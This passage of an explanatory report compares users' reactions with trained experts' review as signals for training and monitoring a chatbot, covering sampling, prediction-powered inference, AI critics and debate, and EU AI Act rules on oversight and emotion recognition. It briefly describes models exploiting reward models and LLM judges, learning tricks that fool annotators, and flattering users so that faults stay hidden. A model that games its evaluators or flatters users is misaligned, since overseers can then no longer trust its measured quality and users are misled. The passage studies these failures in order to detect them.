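A physician who checks the dose gives the twelve-tablet answer a low score, so training on her scores should make that error rarer. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't target gullible ones as it can with users. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

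However, a reward model or an LLM judge has to stand in for the experts during training, and the model being trained can exploit the stand-in's mistakes even if the experts never make any. The rubric studies mostly address this problem, showing that a model can exploit a language model that applies written criteria. This is quite different from fooling a physician who reads the answer and can object to anything in it.

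None of these studies trained two copies of the same model, one on users' reactions and one on trained evaluators' verdicts, and compared the results against independently checked facts. Meta used both signals, but it kept the weight on the annotators' comparisons fixed and never trained on hearts alone. Wen and colleagues compared imperfect rewards with correctness, but their correctness reward came from an answer key, not from experts judging each answer.

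The GPT-4o case doesn't fill this gap either. OpenAI used its testers' impressions to check the finished model, and it doesn't describe training the model to please them. If it had trained the model that way, the model might have learned to feel right to the testers while still agreeing with users who were wrong.

For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to decide whether to give both signals the same number of judgements or the same budget. Trained evaluators would probably have the advantage with the same number of judgements, but with the same budget, a developer could collect far more reactions from users. The researchers would need to test both models on errors that users can see and on errors they can't. They would also need to run these tests at several points during training, because a signal that works well at first may fail later.

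## Using spontaneous signals and trained review together

Developers can use both signals without knowing which would do better in such a comparison. They can use users' reactions to choose which conversations trained reviewers read, and use reviewers' verdicts on a small sample to correct an estimate based on everyone's reactions. AI critiques or debates can also help reviewers assess answers that are hard to check alone.

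### Sending complaints to reviewers

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, and software flags 4,000 of them because the user complained, rephrased a request or clicked thumbs-down. Suppose also that 9,500 of all 100,000 conversations contain a real fault, including 60% of the flagged ones, though the developer doesn't know this. Reviewers with time to read 500 conversations would find about 300 with faults if they read only flagged ones, but fewer than 50 if they chose at random from all 100,000.

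A flag can also lead reviewers to a fault that the user missed. The man with the headache complained only about the missing table, but a physician who opens his conversation because of that complaint can see the twelve-tablet dose.

However, reviewers who read only flagged conversations never see the ones that left users satisfied. Even if they read all 4,000 flagged conversations, they would find 2,400 faults and miss 7,100. They could not tell from their results that they had missed any, because 60% of the flags would be right whether the other conversations contained 7,100 faults or none.

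Reviewers therefore need to review some unflagged conversations chosen at random. If they read 400 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones, they will find about 240 faults in the flagged conversations and 7 in the unflagged ones. Seven faults in 100 conversations suggest about 6,700 in all 96,000 unflagged ones. With so few reviews, the true number could plausibly be between 3,300 and 13,200, but even the lowest figure is higher than the number of faults in all the flagged conversations.

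A random sample is still a poor way to find rare faults. If a dangerous answer occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including one. Developers can sample more heavily from subjects where a hidden error could do serious harm, such as medicines, and give those reviews less weight when they calculate the overall fault rate.

The same blind spot appears when an AI system's confidence determines what people check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They replaced its verdicts with crowdworkers' majority verdicts on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. But by these figures, about 125 of the AI's 236 or so errors were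 on sentences where it was more confident, which nobody would have checked in practice.

### Correcting a cheap estimate with a small sample

A random sample can also correct the fault rate that users' reactions suggest. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains it as a cheap average plus a correction for its bias:

corrected estimate = average cheap label in the large set + average of (trained label − cheap label) in the random sample

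The cheap labels in this research are often an LLM judge's scores, but users' reactions can fill the same role. In the chatbot example, reactions suggest that 4% of the 100,000 conversations are faulty. Experts then review 500 conversations chosen at random from the full 100,000. They find faults in 9% of this sample, while reactions suggest about 3.5%. Reactions therefore understate the fault rate by about 5.5 percentage points, and adding this to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of about 9.5%.

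This estimate happens to be exactly right, but a different 500 conversations would have given a different answer. If 60% of the flags in the sample are right, the experts' judgements differ from the reactions in roughly 42 of the 500 conversations. That gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 12%. Collecting reactions from another million conversations would hardly narrow this range, but reviewing 2,000 conversations instead of 500 would halve it.

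The experts' own figure of 9% has almost the same margin of error, so the reactions added very little. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method greatly reduces uncertainty when the cheap ratings are close to the experts' ratings, but here the reactions missed most of the faults. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that completely uninformative cheap labels do not change the number of expert labels required.

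Developers can limit the influence of inaccurate reaction labels by multiplying the labels by a number, λ, in both parts of the formula. A λ of 0 ignores the reactions, and a λ of 1 gives the version above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the experts' sample alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 9.3%. The 500 reviews then provide as much information as about 565 reviews without the reactions. If the reaction labels had a correlation of 0.8 with the experts' verdicts, the 500 reviews would provide as much information as about 1,390.

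The correction works only if the reviewed conversations are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to measure. If the experts had read only flagged conversations, they would have found faults in 60% of them, compared with the 100% implied by the reactions. The correction would then subtract 40 percentage points from 4%, giving an impossible rate of −36%.

A correction can also go out of date. If an updated model flatters users more, the share of flagged conversations might fall to 3% while hidden faults increase. Adding last month's 5.5-point correction would give 8.5%, and the update would look like an improvement. Experts therefore need to review a new random sample after each major update. OpenAI's decision to give hands-on testing more weight adds trained judgement before a launch, but testers who choose what to try don't provide a random sample.

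Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual labels, so the 7,100 unflagged faults would still count as successes if the developer trained a reward model on these labels. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) addresses this problem by combining cheap and expert labels so that, with high probability, few of the final labels are wrong.

This can take a lot of expert time if nothing indicates which unreviewed labels are wrong. In the example, after checking all 4,000 flagged conversations, experts would need to read about 69,000 others to reduce the number of wrong labels from 7,100 to 2,000. An LLM judge might help them find suspicious conversations, but it can miss some kinds of evidence too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that one overlooked fixes prompted by users' complaints.

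### Giving reviewers AI help

An AI critic lists possible faults for a reviewer to check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research showing that trained critics catch more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people do, but also invent some. It also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers found nearly all the flaws planted in statistical analyses but flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. When few scripts are faulty, most of such a critic's warnings can be false, as with the brain decoders, and the reviewer has to work out which ones are.

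In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Their average error, measured against a researcher's reference scores, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The researcher had also seen the AI's comments, so some of this gain may reflect agreement with the AI rather than better judgement.

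Dong and colleagues also changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to see whether the teachers would notice. The teachers rated how much they agreed with each score, and these ratings separated 26 planted errors from sound scores with an AUC of 0.77. The teachers usually agreed less with the errors, but not reliably. The conditions also made the errors easier to notice, because the errors were large, the teachers could check them against the video, and the researchers had warned them that the assistant might be wrong.

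Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, so the results don't show how often real products mislead radiologists.

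The type of help matters too. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on crowdworkers who were checking facts. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, raising the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Adding the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely too much on the AI. But as the crowdworkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. Help designed for novices may therefore not suit trained reviewers.

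Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. A person who couldn't find the flaw in one argument may recognise it when the other debater points it out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 non-experts on the topics across five experiments. About half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim in three short rounds.

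The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer, right or wrong, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap in final accuracy. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

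Combining judges' votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised post-debate accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy. In a larger pool of the participants, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. A developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

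An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested people on claims about COVID-19. Among those sceptical of the scientific consensus, debate raised accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%, and a single adviser raised it from 59.3% to 64.3%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Neither study tested debate on trained reviewers.

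Reviewers should work without AI help when they label the random sample used to correct an LLM judge. If they see the judge's verdicts and drift towards them, the measured gap between their labels and the judge's will shrink. Users' reactions can have the same effect. In the chatbot example, suppose the experts let a third of the unflagged faults pass because the user seemed happy. They would find faults in 6.7% of the sample instead of 9%, and the corrected estimate would fall from 9.5% to 7.2%. Rating each answer before reading the user's reply would help prevent this.

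### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make trained oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in credit scoring and migration. *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 14* requires that these people be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

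*Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

A company could therefore use complaints to choose which decisions to check, but couldn't rely on untrained users' complaints as its only oversight. The two articles don't specify how much training is enough or how many errors an overseer must catch. The very experienced radiologists who followed wrong suggestions would probably have counted as competent.

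These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

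Article 5 of the EU AI Act already prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, typing patterns, eye tracking and EEG, but not written text. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

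| Practice | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' emotions by webcam and voice | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No |
| Software infers emotions from written text | No |
| A university tracks where students look during an online exam | No |
| The university also uses eye tracking to detect anxiety | Yes |

The ban covers contractors and virtual workplaces, so it can protect evaluators who work from home. It is less clear whether a company could use EEG to detect when its reviewers notice an error. The Act lists surprise and satisfaction as emotions, and the guidelines call for a broad interpretation, so decoding whether employees were satisfied with an answer would be legally risky. A decoder that detected only that a reviewer perceived a mistake might fall outside the ban, but the guidelines don't discuss this case.

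The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. A factory might be able to justify a robot that reads workers' emotions from their faces to avoid injuring them, but not one that does so only to assemble parts more accurately. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk.

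The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over the Act's prohibited practices.

### Consent and privacy

Unlike people who click thumbs-down, people wearing an EEG headset can't choose which reactions to reveal to the developer. Gaze recordings could also show that someone lingered on a paragraph about a particular disease. People can't know what a better decoder might later extract from the same recordings, so their consent to one use shouldn't count as consent to others.

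Consent is especially doubtful when an employer asks for it, because employees may think it risky to refuse. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority stressed that employees were vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

The legal status of gaze and brain data is also uncertain. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is biometric only if it can identify a particular person, while the AI Act's definition has no such condition. The European Commission says each definition should apply only within its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. On the Commission's reading, the same gaze recording could be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the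 GDPR.

Developers could reduce the risks by decoding the recordings on the user's device, sending only the result and deleting the recordings. They should also make it easy for users to refuse recording without losing access to the product. But if only a fifth of users agree to gaze tracking, the results may not apply to everyone else. Reviewing a random sample of conversations could reveal any difference only if the sample included people who had refused tracking.

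Trained review raises its own privacy problem. Users who report a bad answer may expect someone to read the conversation, but a random sample also has to include people who never complained. The man with the headache, for example, may not have expected a physician to read about his symptoms. Developers can ask permission in advance and remove names and addresses, but they have to leave in his age, scalp pain and aching jaw because the physician needs those details to see that the answer missed a dangerous disease.
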